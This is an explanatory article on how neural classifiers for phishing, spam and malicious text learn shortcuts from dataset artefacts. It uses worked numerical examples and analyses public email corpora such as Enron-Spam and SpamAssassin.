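# Spurious correlations and overfitting in neural classifiers that detect malicious email and text

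## What does a score of 99% "malicious" mean, and what is a shortcut?

A malicious-text classifier is a program that takes a message and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the message is harmful. Email providers, phone companies, online forums and builders of AI assistants use these programs because nobody could check all that traffic by hand. Developers rarely write a modern classifier's rules themselves. Instead, they collect thousands of messages already labelled "malicious" or "harmless", and a training procedure finds a rule that reproduces the labels. Sometimes that rule has little to do with the threat. The classifier can then give a harmless message a probability near 1 because of a quirk in how its developers gathered the examples, and nobody can tell this from the number alone.

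The first definition in the *phishing* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attempt to get sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, by posing as a legitimate business or a reputable person. Spam is a wider category. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, describe it as unsolicited email that is often malicious, though plenty of it is only unwanted advertising, and people disagree about what is unwanted. Specialists call legitimate email "ham". *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) introduced a dataset with separate classes for phishing, spam and valid mail, and used it to test two large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). Both detected phishing well but had trouble telling spam from ham.

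Detectors of abusive messages flag insults, threats and harassment, mostly on social platforms and in chat. Prompt injection is a newer kind of malicious text that tries to take over an AI system's instructions. SC Media reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, defines it as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. An attacker can type the instruction into a chatbot or hide it in a public web page that the model later retrieves.

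### From text to score

In an invented example, Tom, who runs a print shop, sends a genuine email to a customer. Her employer's mail system puts a warning word in front of the text of all mail from outside the company, so the email reads: "EXTERNAL. Hi Ana, here is the invoice for the March print run. Could you verify the delivery address? Regards, Tom."

A classifier does arithmetic, so the text must first be converted into numbers, called features. An old and still common method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), ignores word order, counts each word, and weights the count by the word's rarity. In its simplest version, a word's value is its count in the message multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of training messages and n is the number that contain the word. With 10,000 training emails, a word found in 500 of them gets ln 20, or 3.00, per occurrence, while a word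 found in 5,000 gets ln 2, or 0.69.

The simplest classifier to put on top of these features is logistic regression, which has one weight per feature: positive if the feature counts towards "malicious", negative if it counts against. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the standard recipe: multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and add a constant called the bias. With invented weights, the sum for Tom's email looks like this (the remaining words have weights close to zero):

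| Word | Training emails with it | TF-IDF value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| external | 5,000 | 0.69 | +7.0 | +4.85 |
| invoice | 500 | 3.00 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| verify | 800 | 2.53 | +0.3 | +0.76 |
| regards | 4,000 | 0.92 | −0.8 | −0.73 |
| (bias) | | | | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | | **4.68** |

The total, z, is the logit. It can be any number from minus to plus infinity, so a further step squeezes it into the range 0 to 1. That step is the sigmoid function:

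score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Inverting the same formula gives the logit as the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Tom's logit of 4.68 therefore corresponds to odds of about 107 to 1 on "malicious" and a score of 0.99. The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so a large difference in accumulated evidence may change the score only in the third decimal place. A logit of 7, for example, gives 0.999.

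The other common route uses the internal vectors of a language model as features. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) compares the two routes on the same emails, using TF-IDF with logistic regression for one and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the other. Such a model splits the message into word pieces and passes them through several layers, each of which recomputes a vector (a list of numbers) for every piece using the pieces around it. The last step is again a weighted sum squeezed into the range 0 to 1. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. But word order now counts, and nobody chose the features. No single number stands for "invoice", and nobody can read off a table like Tom's.

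### From score to decision

The operators of a mail system pick a threshold and flag every email that scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, describes one email that scores 0.99 and another that scores 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The right threshold depends on how rare spam is and on whether it is worse to flag a legitimate email or to miss a spam email.

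To see how good the decisions are, people check a sample by hand and count. Suppose the sample has 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| **Let through** | 10 (false negatives) | 870 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious (90 out of 120, or 75%). Recall is the share of malicious emails that the classifier flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags (30 out of 900, or 3.3%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It is 0.82 here and always lies nearer the lower of P and R. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which is 96%. It is the highest of these figures but the least informative, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%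 on this sample.

Precision also depends on the share of emails that are malicious. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that figures for true and false positives can hide poor precision where attacks are rare. If the recall and false-positive rate in the table stay the same but only 100 of 10,000 emails are malicious, the classifier catches 90 of them and flags 330 harmless ones, so precision drops to 21%.

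### What the 0.99 measures

Tom's email is one of those false positives, and its score is very high because of how training sets the classifier's weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that training chooses the weights that make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. It does this by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over those examples. For a malicious example, the loss is −ln(score), which is 0.36 for a score of 0.70 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The weights are adjusted only to reduce this loss, without checking whether Tom exists or whether Ana ordered anything.

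A score of 0.99 therefore means roughly that nearly all the training messages resembling this one were labeled "malicious". Resemblance here depends on which features got large weights. Google warns that the probability score "is not reality, or ground truth." A model may be well calibrated on data like its training data, so that nine in ten of the messages it scores at 0.9 really are malicious, but it can lose that calibration on mail from a different source.

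The score also depends on the share of malicious emails in the training data. In the invented example, that share was half, which is close to practice, since the corpus in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* is 51.9% phishing. If the true share in Ana's inbox is 1% and nothing else differs, correcting the score means subtracting ln 99 (about 4.60) from the logit. This lowers the logit to 0.08 and the score for the same email from 0.99 to 0.52.

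### Artefact, spurious correlation, shortcut

Most of Tom's logit comes from the word "EXTERNAL". Deleting only that word lowers the logit from 4.68 to −0.18 and the score to 0.46, just under a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the developers took their phishing examples from a mailbox to which people forward suspicious messages, where software stamps "EXTERNAL" on every email that arrives. Their harmless examples came from a company's internal archive, where emails have no stamp. All 5,000 malicious training emails then contain the word, and none of the 5,000 harmless ones do. The stamp is an artefact, a regularity that comes from how the developers collected the data rather than from the threat. The link between the stamp and the label is a spurious correlation, because it is perfect in the training data but does not hold in Ana's inbox, where every supplier's email has the stamp. The weight of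 +7.0 is the shortcut, the decision rule based on this correlation. An artefact can be harmless, since it leads to a shortcut only if a trained model relies on it.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spurious correlations slightly differently. It counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation holds in the world at large. For example, waterbirds really do appear against water more often than landbirds, but the background does not determine which kind of bird it is. The survey calls such correlations world-induced. If all the waterbird photographs in a dataset happen to have a photographer's signature, the correlation is sampling-induced, which is the artefact case.

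Tom's stamp is mostly of the second sort, although the word is weak evidence of phishing, since a good deal of phishing does come from outside the company. The mistake is giving the word too large a weight, which multiplies the odds of "malicious" by 128. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, so developers should define the objective first and then check what the model has learned against it. In their example, an intrusion detector trained on data in which many of the attacks come from one region of the network may learn a range of addresses instead of any pattern of attack. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) keep the problem on their list of pitfalls for research with large language models, and argue that the number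 of parameters in these models makes it worse.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general idea its current name and form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They did not claim to have discovered the phenomenon, which researchers had already studied under other names, such as dataset bias. Their best-known case is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

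The paper also describes a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes were moved around, its accuracy fell to chance. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have separated the training pictures, so testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which of these the network was using.

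### Overfitting, shortcuts and drift in tests

Developers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, for example, pooled 82,255 emails from six public collections and split them at random into 65,804 for training and 16,451 for testing. This is a same-source test, so any peculiarities of the six collections appear in both parts. A cross-dataset test uses messages from a dataset that was not used in training. The same study reserved two more datasets for evaluation only.

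Ordinary overfitting shows up when a model is tested on held-out messages from the same source as its training data. A model with enough capacity can fit accidental details of single training examples, such as a malicious email that happened to mention both Rotterdam and a dentist. New mail from the same source does not repeat the coincidence, so the model performs near perfectly on the training set and clearly worse on the held-out messages, a gap that any competent developer looks for.

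A shortcut leaves no such gap between the training and held-out scores. The malicious emails in the held-out part also carry the stamp, so the rule "EXTERNAL means phishing" works equally well there, and the two scores can both be 99%. Only mail from elsewhere exposes the shortcut, when the model flags stamped ham and misses phishing that has no stamp. A lower score on a second dataset is a reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one, because the messages may be harder or may have been labelled by other people using different standards.

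The second dataset may also simply be newer. Drift is a change in the threat, or in harmless mail, after training. Fernando and Komninos define it as a change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of features x and labels y, and split it in two. P(x) changes when, for instance, attackers switch from fake lottery wins to fake parcel deliveries. P(y|x) changes when the same wording no longer predicts the label as it did before, for instance because real couriers start sending texts that look like the old scams. Either change will make even a model with no shortcut less accurate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that measuring drift requires data with usable dates, because a single snapshot contains no drift however it is split.

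A classifier may detect less phishing in newer data because phishing has changed over time, which is called drift, or because the data comes from a different source. These two causes are easy to confuse. Fernando and Komninos trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on features of web addresses from 2016. It detected 86.3% of phishing addresses in test data from the same source, but only 56.2% in data from 2019, 65.9% in data from 2021 and 56.9% in data from 2024. They attribute the drop to drift, but the data for the four years comes from different repositories, so the source changed along with the date. A model that was steadily becoming outdated would also be unlikely to do better on data from 2021 than on data from 2019. When they trained on earlier addresses and tested on later ones within each of three other datasets, the random forest still detected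 between 93.9% and 96.5% of phishing addresses. Those datasets cover only one to three years each, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of the drop came from the change of source.

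## Why does training favour an artefact over the real signs of a threat?

A classifier that gets worse on mail from a new source may have learned to recognise the old source instead of the threat. Training can cause this even with bug-free code and enough data, as an invented example with only two features can show.

Suppose the training set again has 5,000 phishing emails and 5,000 ham emails. One feature is an artefact, the stamp from the mailbox that supplied most of the phishing. The other is a real sign of a threat, a request for the reader's login details. Assume that the two are independent within each class, so a stamped phishing email is as likely to ask for login details as an unstamped one. Each feature that is present then adds to the logit the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in phishing to its frequency in ham. A missing feature also adds a term, based on how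 often it is missing from each class.

| Feature | In phishing | In ham | Term if present | Term if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | 90% | 1% | ln(0.90/0.01) = +4.500 | ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.293 |
| Request for login details | 60% | 5% | ln(0.60/0.05) = +2.485 | ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.865 |

The classes are the same size, so the logit starts from zero. An email with the stamp but no request for login details has a logit of 4.500 − 0.865 = 3.635, which gives a score of 0.97. An email that asks for login details but has no stamp has a logit of 2.485 − 2.293 = 0.192, which gives a score of 0.55.

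If both emails arrive instead in an inbox where the stamp is equally common in phishing and ham, and where 1 message in 100 is phishing, the stamp's term becomes zero and the starting logit becomes ln(1/99), or −4.595. The first email's true probability of being phishing is then about 0.4% and the second's is about 11%, so the email with the lower score is roughly 25 times as likely to be phishing. Correcting the first email's score for the rarity of phishing lowers it only to 28%, because the sum still includes the stamp's 4.500.

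The model in this example fits its training data correctly. Logistic regression trained on unlimited data from the same sources would produce the same scores. They would be well calibrated on emails from those sources, since 97% of the stamped emails without a request are phishing.

### Several artefacts from one source

A mailbox or archive usually leaves more than one mark on its messages. Suppose the software that adds the stamp also adds a footer and breaks lines at a fixed width. Suppose too that each of these three marks appears in 90% of the phishing and 1% of the ham, independently within each class. When a message has all three, their terms add up to 13.5, or odds of 729,000 to 1 in favour of phishing.

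That sum is correct as evidence about which collection an email came from, because three independent marks identify a collection much better than one does. But all three are linked to phishing only because the developers got most of their phishing from one place. The near-certain score was therefore based entirely on evidence about the email's source, and all three marks fail together where phishing does not come mostly from that place.

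When three marks always occur together, naive Bayes, an older method that estimates each feature's term separately and adds them up, counts the same fact three times. Logistic regression fits all the weights jointly, so the three marks can share the weight that one would have had. They still have an advantage, because the speed at which a model learns a feature matters a great deal, and each training step raises all three weights at once, so their total contribution grows three times as fast as a single mark's would.

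### What the loss rewards

Cross-entropy loss does not depend on why a feature is correlated with a label. In the example, a model that always answers 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The best rule based on the stamp alone has a loss of 0.195, compared with 0.498 for the best rule based on the request alone and 0.145 for the best rule that uses both. A developer who deleted the stamp from the data would see the loss more than triple, and accuracy on held-out mail from the same sources would fall from 95.0% to 77.5%. The developer might well conclude that the deletion had harmed the model and put the stamp back.

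*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off for regression. Reducing a model's reliance on a spurious feature can increase its test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied language models fine-tuned on labelled attacks and harmless prompts to reject injected instructions. They state that training can minimise the loss by relying on a surface feature if that feature shares far more information with the label than the prompt's intent does. The invented stamp gives 0.72 of a possible 1 bit of information about the label, and the request gives 0.28.

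The same holds for fine-tuning in general, the training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset for one task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the updates cannot separate the part of the training signal that made the task learnable from the part that merely accompanied it. In one of its test cases, fine-tuning a model on a right-leaning collection of financial advice from Reddit moved the model's answers to the right on political topics unrelated to money.

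### Why easy features come first

So far, training has favoured the stamp because it predicts the label better than the real signs of a threat do. The way training proceeds can also lead a classifier to favour the stamp when it is the worse predictor.

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In logistic regression, each example contributes to the gradient for the weights of the features it contains, in proportion to its error. A malicious email with a score of 0.50 has an error of 0.50, while one with a score of 0.99 has an error of only 0.01. When training begins, all scores are 0.5, and the average gradient has a magnitude of 0.22 for the stamp's weight and 0.14 for the request's weight. Suppose training fits the stamp first. Most emails then have small errors, and the gradient for the request's weight drops to 0.028, a fifth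 of what it was, because most phishing emails that contain the request already have a high score from the stamp.

In this small model, the request's weight would still eventually reach its proper value. But if the stamp separated the classes perfectly, the errors would shrink towards zero, and so would the updates to the other weights.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave a general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples.

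One experiment trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The training images were coloured, and the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them, so colour was the better guide. In the test images, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images but 23.7% on the test images, while the same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the network was right 9.4% of the time, with almost complete confidence in its answers.

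The network could have learned both the artefact and the real signs of a threat. *Gradient Starvation* borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing in training pushes it further towards learning chess. Learning the arrows is harmful only because the network then fails to learn chess.

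Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found this effect even in a very easy task. The real feature always equals the label, so a straight line is enough to separate the classes, while the spurious feature matches the label with probability p. The first training steps increase the weight on the spurious feature in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps undo this slowly, because the errors are small by then and so the steps are too. The spurious feature's share of the output falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the share requires squaring the time. For example, the share at 1,000 steps would halve only after about a million steps.

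The same factor appears in a rule from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). In its linear model, the real feature has strength β_c (the size of the number it puts into the input) and always matches the label, while the spurious feature has strength β_s and matches with probability α. The model comes to favour the spurious feature when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

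With α at 0.9, training favours the spurious feature only if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the real one. Three identical marks act like a single mark √3 (about 1.73) times as strong, so a mark that is too weak on its own can pass this threshold when the software leaves it in three places.

A feature can be easy to learn because it is strong or because it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones. Even when 249 complex features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features at once left the networks' logits essentially unchanged.

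They got the same result with pictures that had a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another test, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while the complex ones predicted 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of held-out examples right, though they had reached 100% without it.

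A stamp is about as simple as a text feature can be, since it is one word that is present or absent. A request for login details can take hundreds of forms, from "confirm your sign-in" to a polite question from someone posing as the IT department, and some of the same words appear in genuine password reminders. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their result holds beyond their datasets, but the comparison suggests that a detector could rely on the stamp even if the real signs predicted the labels better.

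More training data may or may not steer a classifier away from an artefact. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections, and concludes that the preferred feature depends on the amount of training data. The list of corrections grows with the data and the rule does not, so a complicated rule that makes fewer errors gives the shorter description once the dataset is large enough. But if the artefact is both the simpler and the more accurate rule in the developers' collections, as the stamp is, more email from those collections only reinforces the classifier's preference for it.

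### Memorising the exceptions

The stamp rule misclassifies 550 training emails, because 500 phishing emails have no stamp and 50 ham emails do. In a small model, training on these errors keeps adjusting the weights towards the real signs of phishing. A large model can also fit these emails by memorising them one by one.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models with more than enough capacity to fit every training example. Many different rules can give such a model zero training error. They argue that training picks the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise, because memorising requires larger weights and gradient descent tends towards small ones. In the invented data, this favours the stamp, which leaves 550 exceptions, over the request, which leaves 2,250 because 2,000 phishing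 emails lack it and 250 ham emails contain it.

Sagawa and colleagues tested how network size affects reliance on a shortcut. They trained networks to tell blonde hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whose blonde subjects were men, and gave the rare groups extra weight to offset their small size. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. As the network became wider, its training error fell to zero and its average accuracy improved, but its error on the worst group rose above 60%. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. In simulations, larger models did worse only when a large enough majority of examples fit the shortcut and the spurious feature was sufficiently free of noise relative to the real one.

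Besides adding a few errors of its own, memorisation seems to stop a model from shifting from a spurious feature to the real one. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues this using two simulations in which a spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. In one, the examples have no individual details. The model learns the spurious feature first, but its errors on the exceptions then shift its boundary to the real feature, and it does well on new examples of every kind. In the other, each example also has random details of its own. The model uses those details to fit the exceptions, so the loss goes to zero and the boundary never shifts to the real feature. Emails are full of such details, including names, order numbers, dates and unusual phrases.

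An imperfect artefact is an exception to the earlier point that a shortcut leaves no gap between training and held-out scores. A large model can memorise the messages that don't fit the artefact and score 100% on its training data, but only about 94.5% on held-out mail from the same sources, because the memorised exceptions don't help with new messages. A developer could easily mistake that gap for a little ordinary overfitting and not realise that the 94.5% comes from the artefact.

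Near-duplicate messages make the problem worse. A phishing campaign may send the same template thousands of times with only the name and the link changed. In the earlier example, a malicious email happens to mention Rotterdam. Suppose one ham email mentions it too. With one email on each side, the word's log-odds term is zero. If the collection contains 300 copies of the phishing email, the term becomes ln 300, or 5.70, which is more than the stamp's. A random split with a fifth of the data for testing would put about 240 copies in the training set and 60 in the test set. The model would then pass the test on emails it had in effect already seen, so the test would make a coincidence look like a reliable rule instead of exposing the overfitting.

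Nagarajan and colleagues used images to isolate the effect of duplicating training examples. Their data had two copies of every image, one with a spurious mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed, so the mark carried no information about the label. They then duplicated the images with the agreeing mark until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Networks trained on this set relied more on the mark, even though the duplicates added no new pictures. The effect may be larger or smaller in email, but the cause is the same, because every copy adds to the average that determines how training adjusts the network.

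### Why the scores keep rising

Training can continue after the model classifies every training example correctly, because the loss is still above zero. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, for any classifier with perfect training accuracy, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. For example, a malicious email with a logit of 3 has a score of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. Doubling all the logits raises that email's score to 0.998 and cuts its loss to 0.002, although the model still classifies every email as before and has learned nothing new.

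In the story of Tom's invoice, the word "EXTERNAL" separated the training classes perfectly, so its weight was +7.0 only because training stopped there. Doubling every weight and the bias would lower the training loss and raise Tom's score to 0.9999.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can separate the data, a linear model's weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. In the long run, each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the logits of the examples nearest the boundary and more to all the others. Text data is often separable. If the vocabulary is larger than the number of messages, some weighting of the words will usually fit any set of labels, including wrong ones.

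The growth is harmless for emails on the correct side of the boundary. An email on the wrong side gets a more extreme wrong score at every step. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network for 4,000 passes through its data and recorded what happened after the 50th pass:

| | After 50 passes | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights in the last layer | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
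| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network misclassified fewer of the validation images, which it had not trained on, but its average loss on them more than doubled because it was more confident in the mistakes it still made.

The proof covers linear models and a few special cases of deeper ones. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports similar behaviour in neural networks on tasks known for grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. After training accuracy reached 100%, most of each update scaled up the logits without moving the decision boundary. Developers can limit this growth by stopping training early or by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but limiting the size of the weights does not determine which feature the network relies on. In a two-dimensional example in *Gradient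 Starvation*, weight decay did not make the network use the feature it had neglected.

### How far this applies to large pretrained models

Most of these proofs concern linear models, networks with a single hidden layer, or very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. They typically assume one or two informative features, and nearly all the experiments above used images or synthetic data. A phishing detector built on a pretrained language model differs from these settings in ways that could make it more or less likely to rely on artefacts.

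Pretraining may already have given the model an internal feature for "asks for a password", whatever the wording. The real sign would then be almost as easy to use as the stamp, and the argument from simplicity would be much weaker. Fine-tuning is also often short, which leaves the weights less time to grow. But the result of Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that the correlation from the first few steps matters most in a short run.

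The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, also matters. Much of the theory describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that in one synthetic task plain gradient descent uses only one of two informative features, while a simplified form of Adam uses both. In their experiments, Adam also did better on six datasets with spurious correlations, including the text datasets MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) and CivilComments (online comments). However, switching to Adam made no difference in the two-dimensional example in *Gradient Starvation*, and Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias under several optimisers. Adam probably weakens the effect in some settings without removing it. For standard training on MultiNLI,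 Bayat and colleagues still list an accuracy of 82.4% overall and 67.9% on the worst group.

Evidence is mixed on whether training makes language models overconfident. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, cite earlier studies in which fine-tuned language models became more confident during training whether or not they were right. But *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models, were well calibrated on data like their training data and much less overconfident on other data than models without pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that cross-entropy training produces good calibration if the data comes from the training distribution and the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. This prediction does not extend to models later trained with reinforcement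 learning.

Good calibration on familiar mail does not rule out a shortcut, though, as the stamped email's 0.97 showed.

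## What artefacts do the public email and SMS collections contain?

Real training sets contain marks much like the invented stamp, mainly because of privacy. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) points out that capturing all the email that reaches a mailbox is simple, but getting permission from the owner and every correspondent to publish it is nearly impossible. Researchers therefore take ham from places where it is already public, such as a regulator's files or a mailing-list archive, and malicious mail from elsewhere, such as spam archives or spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam). In *SOK*, a survey of phishing research, Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) report that several studies share the same public phishing emails, but each uses legitimate mail from its own authors or from a private company. In both cases, the two classes have different origins,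 so any trace of an email's origin helps to predict its label.

The table covers the collections that most research uses. The email counts come from *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection* by Champa, Rabbi and Zibran, who removed duplicates, empty messages and non-English messages. The last column lists cues one would expect from how the compilers gathered the mail.

| Collection | Harmless messages | Malicious messages | Harmless / malicious | Likely cues to the source |
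|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam (2006) | Mailboxes of particular Enron employees | Newer spam from elsewhere | 15,791 / 13,976 | Company name, staff names, Houston |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | Public forums, newsletters, the compiler's own mail | Spam sent to ordinary addresses | 4,091 / 1,718 | List names, placeholder hostnames |
| Ling-Spam (2000) | A mailing list for linguists | General spam | 2,401 / 458 | Linguistics vocabulary |
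| TREC 2005 | Enron mail with complete headers | Spam from 2005 in a public archive | 32,329 / 23,085 | Enron names, dates in the text |
| TREC 2006 (English) | Messages crawled from the web | Mostly spam from May 2006 | 12,411 / 4,005 | Topics of the crawled pages, repeated templates |
| TREC 2007 | One server, April to July 2007 | The same server and months | 24,358 / 29,399 | Recipients who get mostly one class |
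| CEAS 2008 | Test mail from a spam-filter competition | The same competition | 17,312 / 21,842 | Dates in 2008, repeated templates |
| Nazario (2015–2022 part) | None | Phishing | 0 / 1,565 | Any sign of origin, including dates and recipient addresses |
| Nigerian Fraud (1998–2007) | None | Letters promising a share of a fortune | 0 / 3,331 | Any sign of origin |
| SMS Spam Collection | Mostly texts from Singapore | Mostly texts reported in Britain | 4,825 / 747 | Regional spelling, currency, phone numbers |

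### Company names and mailing-list topics

Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Cormack and Lynam recount in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that, during the investigation that followed, the US energy regulator released more than a million messages and files from the email folders of 150 employees. Many researchers use this mail as ham. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the paper that introduced Enron-Spam, combined the ham of particular Enron users with fresh spam. The company's name, colleagues' names and the city of the head office therefore occur mainly in the ham.

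A trained classifier does pick these words up. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained logistic regression with TF-IDF features on most of a pool of 53,973 messages from three public datasets, and it classified 95.4% of the held-out messages correctly. They then published some of the largest weights:

| Word | Weight | Counts towards |
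|---|---|---|
| http | +7.1 | phishing |
| remove | +5.9 | phishing |
| enron | −5.4 | legitimate |
| vince | −4.9 | legitimate |
| info | +4.6 | phishing |
| language | −4.2 | legitimate |
| click | +4.2 | phishing |
| med | +4.0 | phishing |
| schedule | −4.0 | legitimate |
| houston | −3.4 | legitimate |
| medication | +3.1 | phishing |

Chakravorty and colleagues trace "enron", "vince" and "houston" to the Enron mail and warn that the model may have overfitted to the corpus. The held-out messages contain the same names, so this is a shortcut rather than ordinary overfitting. Outside Enron, a phishing email would get a lower score just for mentioning Houston.

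Two other weights in the table look suspicious, although the paper does not mark them as artefacts. "Language" is an unexpected word among the strongest signs of legitimate office mail, but it would make sense if part of the ham came from a mailing list for linguists, as it does in Ling-Spam. One of the three datasets may well contain some Ling-Spam mail, because it is almost the same size as Email4S, which was compiled from larger existing collections.

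The weight of "http" is stranger, because the developers deleted web addresses before training. A likely explanation is that Enron-Spam has spaces around its punctuation. Champa and colleagues quote one email from it that contains "e - mail" and another with the time "11 : 15 am". A rule that deletes web addresses would miss one broken up in this way and leave the word "http" behind. If so, the deployed model could hardly ever use the word with the largest phishing weight in the table, because the same preprocessing would delete it from nearly every normally written email.

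The developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, released a set of test mail in 2002. The announcement, *fully-public corpus of mail available*, describes messages from public forums and news websites' newsletters, along with mail that the compiler had sent or had received from people who knew it might become public. These sources leave out most of what an office worker receives, such as invoices and password reminders. The compiler kept the full headers but replaced some hostnames with "example.com". Egressif's *Spam filtering*, a guide to such resources, notes that later releases used "spamassassin.taint.org". Such a placeholder is a pure artefact, and it predicts the label if the compiler replaced more hostnames in one class than in the other.

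The later releases also split the ham by difficulty. The 2,500 messages in the main "easy" part often lack features typical of spam, such as HTML formatting, while the 250 messages in the "hard" part resemble spam much more closely. The whole collection therefore contains few examples of harmless mail that looks commercial for a classifier to train on.

### Collections with only one class

The Nazario and Nigerian Fraud collections contain no ham, so any feature that identifies an email as coming from one of them also reveals its label. To train a classifier on either collection, developers must add ham from another source.

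Champa and colleagues report adding 1,500 legitimate emails to Nazario and 3,000 to Nigerian Fraud, taken from SpamAssassin, CEAS 2008 and the three TREC collections. They trained five kinds of classifier on each mixture. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, scored 100% on every measure for both. The researchers take this as a sign of the datasets' exceptional quality.

The classifiers may have separated the Nazario phishing from the added ham by date. The phishing is from 2015 to 2022, the ham is from 2008 or earlier, and the classifiers had access to the date field. A rule that labels every email dated after 2008 as phishing would score 100% without using the message text. AdaBoost usually combines rules that each test a single feature, so it is well suited to finding such a cutoff, but nobody checked whether it did. The Nigerian Fraud emails overlap in date with the ham,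 and the letters are so distinctive that a very high score on them could be genuine.

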